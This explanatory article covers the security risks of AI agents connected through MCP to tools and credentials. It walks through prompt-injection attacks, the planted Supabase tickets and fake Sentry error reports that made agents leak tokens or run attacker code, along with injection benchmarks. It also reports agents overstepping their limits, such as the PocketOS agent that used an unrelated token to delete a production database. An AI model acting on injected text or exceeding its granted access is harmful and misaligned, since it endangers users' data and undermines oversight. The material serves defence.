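# AI agents connected to untrusted tools or powerful credentials, and why warnings often come only after an incident

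## What does an agent gain when it is given a tool or a credential?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts by calling tools. A tool is a function that another program runs when the model calls it, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. Many tools need a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder use a service. People now connect agents to mailboxes, code repositories and company databases. An agent with far too much access, or with tools from an unchecked source, usually works as smoothly as a safely connected one, so its owner may learn of the danger only after data has leaked or files have disappeared.

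Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have adopted it, and in late 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month. The protocol is widely used, but the download count is a poor measure of the number of users because it includes automated builds.

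### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, ordinary software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

Beretta, Carlock and Pease describe one such exchange in *MCP Tools*. A security analyst wants a summary of the alerts for a machine named "web_test". The analyst's application has already fetched a list of tools from a server, and it sends the model the analyst's question together with each tool's name, description and parameters. The model returns a request to call `get_alerts` with that machine's name. Some applications ask the user for permission at this point. The application then passes the request to the server, which runs the function and returns the alerts. The application calls the model again with the alerts included in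 its input, and the model writes the summary.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and how the text the model reads grows as the conversation goes on. A tool's output from early in a task can therefore still influence calls the model makes much later.

The setup can involve three pieces of software. The host application, such as a chat app or code editor, is where the agent runs and the user adds tools. The MCP server is a program that offers tools to the agent. It is often a small program on the user's own computer, but it can also run remotely. The server may connect to an outside service, such as a search engine or code-hosting site, which has its own accounts and permissions.

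The Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and security policy. It also keeps servers apart, so that no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. That separation does not extend to the model, because the host combines every server's output into the text the model receives. The MCP specification describes tools as "arbitrary code execution" and states that MCP cannot enforce its own security principles at the protocol level, so the user's protection depends on what each host's developers chose to build.

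### What a configuration entry contains

A user can add a local server by editing a short text file. The file below combines two examples from the Model Context Protocol guide for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application. The first server works with files and the second searches the web.

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "-y",
        "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
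        "/Users/username/Desktop"
      ]
    },
    "brave-search": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-brave-search"],
      "env": { "BRAVE_API_KEY": "..." }
    }
  }
}
```

The `command` field names the program that the host will launch, here `npx`, which fetches and runs software packages. The `args` field lists the arguments for `npx`. The first, `-y`, confirms the installation in advance, so `npx` does not prompt the user. The next is the package name, and the file server's entry also lists the folder that the server may use. The `env` field sets environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. Here it holds the key that the search server sends to Brave, the search company. Once the user restarts the application, it launches both servers and their tools become available.

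These fields hold what the host needs to make the connection work, but very little of what a person would need to judge it. They don't record what the key permits, who wrote the package, or which files the process can reach apart from the named folder. An entry for a company's live customer database, with an administrator's password in `env`, would have the same fields. Each of these two entries is ordinary, but together they give one agent access to private files, text from strangers and a way to send data out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

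### Why a local server can reach all of a user's files

Operating systems generally attach file permissions to user accounts. A program that the user starts runs under the user's account, and so does any program it launches. An MCP server that the host launches can therefore normally open anything the user can, including saved passwords and the private keys that give access to other machines. The Model Context Protocol guide states that the server "can perform any file operations you can perform manually".

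The folder in the example entry is an instruction that the server's own code has to enforce. It does not change those permissions, and the code can be wrong. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in the Filesystem server. The server checked only whether a requested path began with the same characters as the permitted folder, so permission for a folder named "Desktop" would also have given access to a neighbouring folder, "Desktop-old".

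The principle at stake is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Huang and colleagues turn it into a test with two sets. Take a tool *t* in a deployment *d*. Reach(*t*) contains every file read or write that the tool could perform under some argument an outsider is able to influence. B(*t*; *d*) contains the reads and writes that the tool's description and its deployment justify. The tool breaks the rule when

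Reach(*t*) ⊈ B(*t*; *d*),

that is, when at least one thing it can do falls outside what its purpose justifies. One of their cases is a tool that marks files for inclusion in the next saved version of a software project. It also accepted files from outside the project, and a second tool, which displays pending changes, then returned their contents. Neither call would have looked odd to a user who saw only the tool's name.

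Testing can reveal what a tool is able to do. Finding out what it should be allowed to do is harder, because often nobody has written it down. For example, a parameter that takes a file path shows that the tool can be pointed at files, but not which files it should access. Huang and colleagues had to infer the intended limits from launch settings, source code and a language model's draft. An ordinary user who wants to apply least privilege faces the same problem with less information.

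A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, network and processes that a program can reach. Because the boundary lies outside the program, it holds even when the program's own checks fail. Huang and colleagues tested this by running each suspect tool three times, first with a harmful request and no sandbox, then with a normal request inside a sandbox, and finally with the harmful request inside the sandbox. In 150 confirmed instances, the first run exposed a planted secret, the second worked normally, and the third exposed nothing. The team counted an instance only if all three runs had these results, so the figure is not a success rate for sandboxes. It does show that a sandbox can stop the leak in many real tools without breaking their ordinary use.

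### Credentials and their scopes

File permissions limit what an agent can do on the user's own machine. On an outside service, the limit is the credential's scope, the set of operations and data it permits. One key to a staff directory may let an agent look up a telephone number while another lets it delete every account, and the two keys can look much alike. In Infosecurity Magazine, a developer of identity software for OneLogin applies least privilege to such credentials, recommending read-only access for a lookup tool and no write access for a reporting tool.

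A key in the `env` field has whatever scope its creator gave it, perhaps years earlier and for some other purpose. As the same article points out, the configuration file is plain text and every local server runs with the user's permissions, so any server can read the keys meant for the others. Even an untrustworthy server may therefore gain the authority of the most powerful one on the machine.

OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, lets a user give an application access to a service without pasting in a key. The application sends the user's browser to a page run by the service. The user logs in there, and a consent screen names the application and lists the scopes it requests. If the user approves, the service returns a short code, which the application exchanges for an access token. The application attaches that token to its requests, and the service should refuse any request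 outside the approved scopes. A server can also use the granted scopes to determine which tools it offers, so under a narrow grant the model may never receive a delete tool.

An agent's access depends heavily on who picks the scopes on the list, and that is usually not the user. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends granting minimal scopes at first and adding more as the work requires them. But if a server doesn't indicate which scopes an operation needs, the protocol's fallback is for the client, the component inside the host that connects to the server, to request every scope the server lists. The rationale is that a general-purpose client doesn't know enough to choose, so the authorization service and the user should decide. The user may not know enough either, though, and the same guidance warns that people decline dialogs that list too many scopes.

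An agent's permissions can also accumulate during a task. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and require additional privileges, and that a client requesting a new scope should preserve those it requested before. This spares the user from repeating old approvals, but late in a long task the token may permit much more than the current step requires.

### Two ways to come to harm

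Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. It is possible because a language model receives instructions and data, including the user's request, tool descriptions, web pages and emails, as a single stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train a model to give the user's words more weight, but the model still has to infer from the text itself which sentences are instructions and which are information. A sentence in an email can therefore act as a command, and so can one in a tool's description, even if the agent never calls that tool, because the host supplies the descriptions at the start. Beretta and colleagues therefore treat every addition to the text a model receives as a possible route of attack.

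Harm can also happen without an attacker. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete old test records and gives it a credential that also works on the live ones. If the agent misreads a table name, it could destroy the business's data. Faulty tools can do the same. Model Context Protocol guidance on local servers lists both attackers and "bugs in legitimate servers" as possible causes of irrecoverable data loss.

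People often confuse attacks through malicious text with an agent's own mistakes, which leads to worse remedies. A filter that recognises malicious text doesn't help when an agent misreads a table name. A key without access to live records limits the damage in both cases. However, narrow access makes an agent stop more often to ask for more, and nobody can list in advance everything an open-ended task will need. The protocol's guidance makes some allowance for this by letting servers request scopes they expect the client to need soon.

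### Setup warnings and approval prompts

A person can receive a caution at two moments. A setup warning is a message about the risk of a configuration, shown by the host when the user makes or changes a connection. An approval prompt is a request, made while the agent is working, to allow one particular action.

For the file server above, a setup warning could show that the program will run with all of the user's permissions, or that the agent already has a web search tool. It could not show which files the agent will later open. An approval prompt can show that the agent is about to overwrite a particular document, and a user who reads it can refuse. But the prompt covers only one call at a time. A file read followed by a web search may look reasonable at each step, even when the search sends out the file's contents.

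Approving a call also does not confine the program that carries it out. In the cases that Huang and colleagues studied, approval let the call through, and the server kept the user's full file permissions while it ran. The Model Context Protocol guide therefore overstates the protection when it tells users that approving each action gives them "full control" over what the agent can access and modify. Approval protects users even less if they don't read the prompt, and Beretta and colleagues report, without giving figures, that users now accept tool calls wholesale.

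The protocol's rules are stricter for installing some servers than for calling tools. Under the tools specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a tool call, which makes the approval prompt a recommendation. Installation has a firm requirement. Under *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a host that offers one-click installation of local servers "MUST" first show the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous and obtain the user's approval. This rule does not cover servers already on the machine or those a user adds by editing the configuration file by hand, as the guide for Claude Desktop instructs. The guide's caution about file permissions appears in a note below the example.

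## When does a set of connections become dangerous?

The file server and the search server in the example configuration would each pass an inspection, because the first sends nothing out and the second has no documents to send. A reviewer who checks tools one at a time would miss that an agent with access to both could use the search server to send out documents from the file server.

*ToolGuardian* (2026), a paper on security policies for agents' tools, describes a similar pair of tools. Its vetting policy rejects any tool that combines access to sensitive data with outside communication. A database reader passes because it sends nothing out, and a client for updating projects on the code-hosting site GitHub passes because it reads nothing sensitive. Data can leak only when an agent uses the reader and then the client, so the system has to catch the leak while the agent is running.

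*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes a complete theft of this kind. The agent had two add-ons, one that read the user's inbox and one that sent business emails, and neither was malicious. The user asked it to check the emails and "handle what's needed". An attacker posing as a business partner had emailed to ask for messages about an audit, and the agent sent them. But the attacker knew which add-ons the user had installed, and many real attackers would not.

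### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together make such thefts possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An agent is exposed to untrusted content if attacker-controlled text or images can reach the model by any route. An agent with all three capabilities can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it out.

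The agent's ability to send data out is the easiest part to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can pass stolen information to an attacker, even if the request only loads an image. A link that the user clicks can do the same. Disconnecting the email tool may therefore leave several other ways for data to get out.

The number of tools is also a poor guide to the danger, because one tool can supply more than one capability. A mailbox holds private messages, and anyone who knows the address can add text to it. GitHub's official MCP server supplied all three capabilities. An agent using it could read issues that strangers had filed on public projects, open private repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code.

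Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this fault, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. He argues that such fixes cannot protect people who combine tools themselves, and that they have to avoid the combination. I think this goes a little too far, because the host application has a list of everything the user has connected, even though the maker of a single server does not. The application's developers could restrict some combinations or at least warn users about them.

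A more serious limitation is that the trifecta covers only data theft. It does not cover an agent that deletes a customer's account on a stranger's instruction, because no data leaks. Willison acknowledged this gap when Meta published a broader rule in October 2025.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is advice for developers until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

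- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by overwriting a record or making a booking. A session lasts as long as the model keeps the same accumulated text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

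Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. Any of three restrictions would block the theft, but each makes the assistant less useful. The developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, but then it can't help with mail from strangers. The developer could keep it away from real mailboxes, which makes it useful for little except testing. Or the assistant could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, so it can't reply to anyone else unattended.

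An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent browses the web, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The order matters because any malicious text from the web is still in the model's input. Cutting off communication may not be enough, because that text could still make the agent alter the internal systems if it can write to them.

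Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to such systems could only change things somewhere harmless, such as a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it requires somebody to decide which systems matter, which may be hard to judge when making a connection.

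The rule is also weak because it applies only within a single session. Suppose an agent reads a web page and saves a summary to a file. A second agent, with access to private data and a way to send it out, then opens the file in a new session. The file may still contain a stranger's text, so the second agent follows the rule only if its developer treats the file as untrusted.

Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly and that human approval does not suit some tasks people want done in the background. The rule is still more useful than general advice to be careful, because a developer can check a design against it before anyone has attacked the system.

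### Tracing a path through one set-up

In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis described an attack on a developer who had connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to the MCP server of Supabase, a database provider. The database held customer support tickets. Row-level security rules decided which rows of a table each user could see, but the agent's key had a role that bypassed them. Willison (2025) noted in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that this one server supplied all three parts of the trifecta.

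The connections form a small graph, in which each arrow shows where text or data can flow:

```
customer writes ---> tickets ----+
                                 |
                                 v
                 private ----> AGENT ----> ticket ----> customer
                 tables                    replies      reads
```

An attacker files a ticket that contains instructions. The agent reads the ticket when the developer asks it to list the latest ones. If the agent follows the instructions, it queries a private table of access tokens and posts the contents as a reply to the ticket, where the attacker reads them. Row-level security correctly limits the attacker to tickets he is allowed to see, but it doesn't stop the agent from copying the tokens into one of those tickets.

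The same reasoning gives a general test. Suppose an agent keeps everything it reads in one context, and that it has *u* sources that outsiders can write to, *p* private stores and *x* channels that outsiders can read. An instruction from any source could direct the agent to any store and then to any channel, so the number of possible theft paths is

*u* × *p* × *x*.

Three sources, four stores and two channels make 24 paths, and one more channel adds 12. If any of the three numbers is zero, there are no paths. One harmless-looking addition can therefore change the risk of the whole set-up.

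A path shows only that a theft is possible. *X-AgentRed* (2026) uses a more detailed graph to test agents that work across several services. The graph links one tool to another when the first can produce something the second needs to run. The paper cautions that a link does not guarantee the second tool will run, and that the same path can be harmless or harmful depending on the information, permissions and state. A program that reports every path would therefore flag many set-ups that never cause harm, which is a problem for the scanners discussed later.

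The developer can break the Supabase path at any of four places:

| Connection removed | One way to do it | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| From tickets to agent | Show the agent only ticket numbers, dates and status | Summaries of what customers wrote |
| From private tables to agent | Use a key that can read only tickets, or a copy of the database with invented records | Help that depends on real account data |
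| From agent to replies | Make the database connection read-only | Replies and all other database changes by the agent |
| From replies to customer | Have a member of staff release each reply | Immediate, unattended answers |

The developer in this case had only asked for a list of tickets, so they could have removed the agent's access to the private tables and its ability to reply without affecting the task. But they would have had to restore that access later if they wanted the same agent to investigate a customer's account or answer a ticket. People grant broad access partly to avoid changing the settings each time.

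Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode, and Willison agreed that it would block the route used to leak the tokens here. But it only blocks routes through that server, so if the editor also has a web tool, the agent could send the tokens out that way. Keeping the private tables out of the agent's reach is more reliable because it still works when someone connects another tool later.

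A developer can also split the agent. In a Hacker News discussion under the same title, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), a commenter proposed that one model context read the tickets and another run the database queries, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. The commenter added that Cursor can't do this because it has a single context. The split helps only if the code strictly limits what it passes on. It could pass on a ticket number or a category from a fixed list, but if it forwards the customer's words, any instructions in them will also reach the context that runs the queries.

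This was a research demonstration, with no known real loss. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that nobody had reported a leak of a customer's data through MCP. The company has an interest in saying so, and a leak through ordinary database queries might go unnoticed, but no source contradicts it. Supabase accepted much of the criticism. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to obey commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to find dangerous content, but found that these measures only reduced the risk. It now advises never connecting an agent directly to production data, the live records of a running business. Supabase concedes in the same article that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database.

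### Trusted services that return strangers' text

The Sentry case of June 2026 shows why it isn't enough to judge a connection by the reputation of the company behind it, as many people would. Sentry collects error reports from running software. A website sends its reports with a key that Sentry intends to be public, and anyone who finds the key in the site's code can send reports too. The key only allows writing, so it looks well designed by the standard of least privilege.

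Sentry's MCP server becomes dangerous when a developer connects it to a coding agent that can also run commands. In *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), Tenet Security's researchers describe sending false error reports with text that resembled Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked the agent to fix the open errors, it ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges, which exposed cloud keys and the credentials for private code. The public key let an outsider submit the reports, and the agent's terminal provided both access to private data and a way to send it out.

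Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a false report, but the figure does not show how many had an agent connected to Sentry. In Tenet's controlled tests, more than 100 agents acted on the planted errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives the success rate as 85% across popular products including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data. The article mentions no theft by criminals. Like the Supabase case, this was a demonstration, although Tenet reports that agents ran its code at real organisations.

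Tenet told Sentry about the flaw on 3 June, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and, rather than making a fundamental change, began filtering out one specific string. Sentry has a point, since a service for collecting errors from the public has to accept text from the public. Tenet, which sells security for autonomous agents, concludes that the attack can now be stopped only at the moment the agent acts. That conclusion suits its business but is too narrow, because a developer could also run the agent in a sandbox that holds no credentials, or investigate errors with an agent that has no terminal.

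The risk from a connected service therefore depends on who can write the text it returns. With Sentry, anyone who has seen the website's code can do so. The Next Web finds the same risk in support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation, which can all reach an agent through reputable companies.

### Damage without an attacker

Tracing paths from outsiders' text does not help with an agent's own mistakes, such as the misread table name described earlier. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the underlying point that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions its owner has authorised. The incident at the software company PocketOS, covered in the next section, also involved no attacker.

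Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three near misses inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods, which are units of running software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped all three. These cases show capable agents making dangerous choices while carrying out ordinary requests, but they are a company's examples of its own product working, so they don't show how often such checks fail.

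Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two would have flagged these tasks if every input had been trustworthy. One of Meta's own examples is a coding agent that changes a company's production systems and seldom stops for approval. The design meets the rule because filters keep untrusted text away from the agent, but a single mistaken command could still destroy live data. Meta says that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege.

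Checking for the risk of accidents is simpler than tracing a path, because a set of connections is dangerous if the credential allows even one action that nobody could undo. A key without permission to delete prevents deletions, and backups that the same key can't reach make them recoverable. With the restricted key, a person has to carry out legitimate deletions, but for most businesses these are rare enough that the restriction is worthwhile.

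### Do newer models remove the danger?

These demonstrations relied on models that fell for tricks, and newer models do so less often. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a benchmark in which a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5%. Other companies' models did worse. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15.

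Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%. The measured rate was 20.0%, probably because some scenarios almost never work while others work fairly often. An attacker who can find the easier scenarios will do better than the average.

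The strongest evidence for the objection comes from an evaluation by Trajectory Labs that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026. Anthropic also makes the models that did best in it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times on each configuration and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

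| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode | 0% for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it judges risky. With this check switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Auto-review made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

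The test allows only a limited comparison between the companies. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic says the results are better read as a measure of the underlying models, and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

Zero successes also do not rule out risk from attacks of exactly this kind. Ten runs of the same scenario resemble each other, so 72 scenarios is a better measure of the sample size than 720 attempts. If the scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, zero successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks succeeding within ten tries in up to about 4% of scenarios.

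The larger limitation is that Trajectory Labs did not tune the attacks to the models it reported on. It optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the reported results. It is hard to say which models this favoured. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might carry over better to other Claude models, or Anthropic might already have trained Opus 4.7's weaknesses out of its successors. A determined attacker would tune the attack against the model the victim uses.

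Adapting attacks has made them far more successful in earlier tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Willison summarises, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. By revising each attack in response to earlier failures, the team got past most of them more than 90% of the time. One filter, Model Armor, had stopped every fixed attack but let through 90% of the adapted ones. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence will hold against an attacker who keeps trying, though the study predates the models of 2026 and can't show that Opus 5 would do as badly.

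Other recent results are much less reassuring than the Trajectory Labs figures. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, reports a test by Singh, Yang and Chen in which 66.5% of malicious GitHub issues got past every safeguard in Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. None of the rejections came from the agent products' own defences. The results probably differ because the harmful request in a GitHub issue arrives as the task itself. A developer who hands an issue to a coding agent wants it to do what the issue asks, so a model trained to ignore stray instructions in its data has little basis for rejecting the request.

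A more resistant model is less likely to follow a dangerous path, so anyone who has to run such a set-up should prefer one. But the path stays in the configuration, and the model may change. In the benchmark Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, another version of the same OpenAI model. A user who switches from Opus 5 to Luna in an application that offers both would face that much higher risk with the same tools and keys.

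## What could have been seen before the known incidents?

Researchers looking for faults carried out the attacks on Supabase and Sentry users as demonstrations. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 did real harm, or at least led to break-ins at real organisations. Almost any fault looks obvious afterwards, so a fair way to judge a check is by whether someone could have run it at the time, with access they already had and some reason to run it.

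### PocketOS and the token for managing domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its live database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent Railway a single request that deleted the live database's volume and the backups attached to it in nine seconds.

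Crane had created the Railway token himself, on a date he doesn't give, to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. The token then stayed in a file the agent could read. Nobody had connected the agent to Railway by adding a tool, so there was no setup step at which Cursor would have shown a warning. The natural time for a warning was when Railway issued the token.

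Crane says that Railway gave no warning at that point that the token could delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it had he known. It is easy to say afterwards that he would have acted differently, but Railway largely concedes that it gave no warning. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token had the widest scope available and that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

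The two accounts disagree about whether Crane could have used a narrower token. He says that every Railway token has full power over the account and that customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, which the customer can narrow further to a single environment such as staging. Crane was therefore wrong that narrower tokens didn't exist, though others may have made the same mistake. When a customer called sungkhum raised the incident on Railway's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, someone replied that scoped keys "would be nice".

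Crane has a valid point that Abdelwahab's list doesn't answer. The tokens differ in how much of the account they cover, but the list doesn't mention one that can change domains but not delete data. Custom domains usually point to the live service, so a token for managing them needs access to the production project. If it could also delete volumes there, choosing the narrowest suitable token would not have saved the database.

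PocketOS could have found several of the weaknesses beforehand:

- **The token on the disk.** A search of the files that the agent could read would have turned it up. The search would not have revealed what the token could do, so someone would also have had to look up its scope at Railway.
- **The immediate deletion.** Railway's dashboard kept a deleted volume for 48 hours, but a deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway knew this. A customer who had only used the dashboard had good reason to expect the same delay everywhere.
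- **The backups.** Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest other copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The age of that copy was probably the easiest fault to find. Anyone at PocketOS could have found it by practising a recovery, without knowing anything about agents.

An approval prompt would have given a reader less information. The request contained the word "volumeDelete" and a long identifier, but it didn't show that the volume held production data. Crane doesn't say whether he had let Cursor run commands without asking. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such explanations are weak evidence of why a model acted, but a person approving the request could easily have made the same guess. According to Crane, Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules both prohibited the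 agent from taking destructive steps unasked. He concludes that the service has to enforce such limits itself, and the incident supports his conclusion.

The loss was discovered almost immediately, and Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Sources disagree on the date of the deletion. Crane places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives 24 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and is the date of Crane's post.

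When Crane posted, PocketOS was running on the three-month-old copy, and after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway later recovered the data, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway had confirmed this. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say outright that the data came from the disaster backups, but docrocket-mad, a customer who wanted the same help, read his post that way in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*.

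Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, however the request is made, and also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab promises only to "take another look" at the token page. The delay is the more valuable change, because it works whatever the token permits and whether a person or an agent makes the mistake. Its main drawback is that data someone wants gone stays on Railway's machines for two more days.

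### Vercel and the "Allow All" grant

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other businesses. One of its employees used an AI product from Context.ai, a much smaller company. The product, released in June 2025, was a workspace where agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets and could also act in the user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a customer.

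Neither company gives the date of the grant, but it can't be earlier than June 2025. The intruder who later stole the token was in Context.ai's systems by March 2026, so the access had been in place for ten months at most by then.

The employee had probably seen an OAuth consent screen. The companies' bulletins don't reproduce it, and Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* says only that the employee clicked something equivalent to "Allow All". The weakness here was how well the application's maker guarded the token, which even a clear consent screen couldn't have shown.

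Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai around February 2026. Context.ai found and stopped the intruder in March, hired outside investigators, informed one customer and closed the consumer product. On 19 April, it learned from Vercel's information that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. The attacker used one of those tokens to get into the Vercel employee's Google account. Vercel (2026) describes how the attacker went from there to internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, which also hold keys in MCP configurations.

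No model obeyed a stranger's instruction or went beyond its task, and the token would have been just as useful to a thief if Context.ai had made a calendar app instead of an AI product. However, AI products make the problem more common, because an agent that works across many applications needs broad access, often while the user is away. The maker of the product holds that access for all its users in one place. Vercel estimates that the wider compromise of Context.ai's application may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

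Vercel's administrators could have found the grant at any time by reviewing the outside applications connected to work accounts. The company now urges other administrators to check for the same application. Before the theft, a review would have shown an unfamiliar application with very broad access but no sign of anything wrong, so the reviewer would have had to object to the breadth alone. Forrester calls the breach predictable and blames a "definition gap", in which an application an employee had signed up for never counted as a vendor. Forrester made that judgement in hindsight, but it rests on access that was visible beforehand.

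A stricter OAuth setting would have depended less on anyone's vigilance. Context.ai says Vercel's configuration appears to have let the employee grant this access to the company's Google Workspace. If broad grants had needed an administrator's approval, the sign-up would have stopped or gone ahead with less access. Context.ai has an interest in drawing attention to Vercel's settings, but Vercel's bulletin does not contradict the claim. However, requiring approval makes employees wait to try new tools, and some will use a personal account instead.

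Context.ai may have had another chance in March, when it could have revoked every user's token as a precaution. Closing the product's servers does not by itself disable a stolen token, which works until it expires or someone revokes it. Neither company says when the attacker first used the Vercel employee's token, so it isn't clear whether revoking the tokens in March would have been in time.

Before the incident, Vercel customers could mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back later. The attacker read variables that customers had not marked. As at Railway, the safer option existed, but customers had to know about it and choose it. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults for environment variables and an overview of them for each team. It doesn't say in its bulletin whether it has also changed which applications its own employees may connect.

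### The postmark-mcp package

Businesses use Postmark to send email, and its owner maintains an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer with the username phanpak copied that server's code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the public registry from which `npx` fetches packages. The first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

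Users connected the package themselves, with a configuration entry that named the package but not its publisher. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, says the developer's public profile looked reassuring, with a real name and a page of legitimate projects. An approval prompt could not have revealed the hidden recipient, because the server added it after the agent had made its request, so the user and the model would both have seen an ordinary email.

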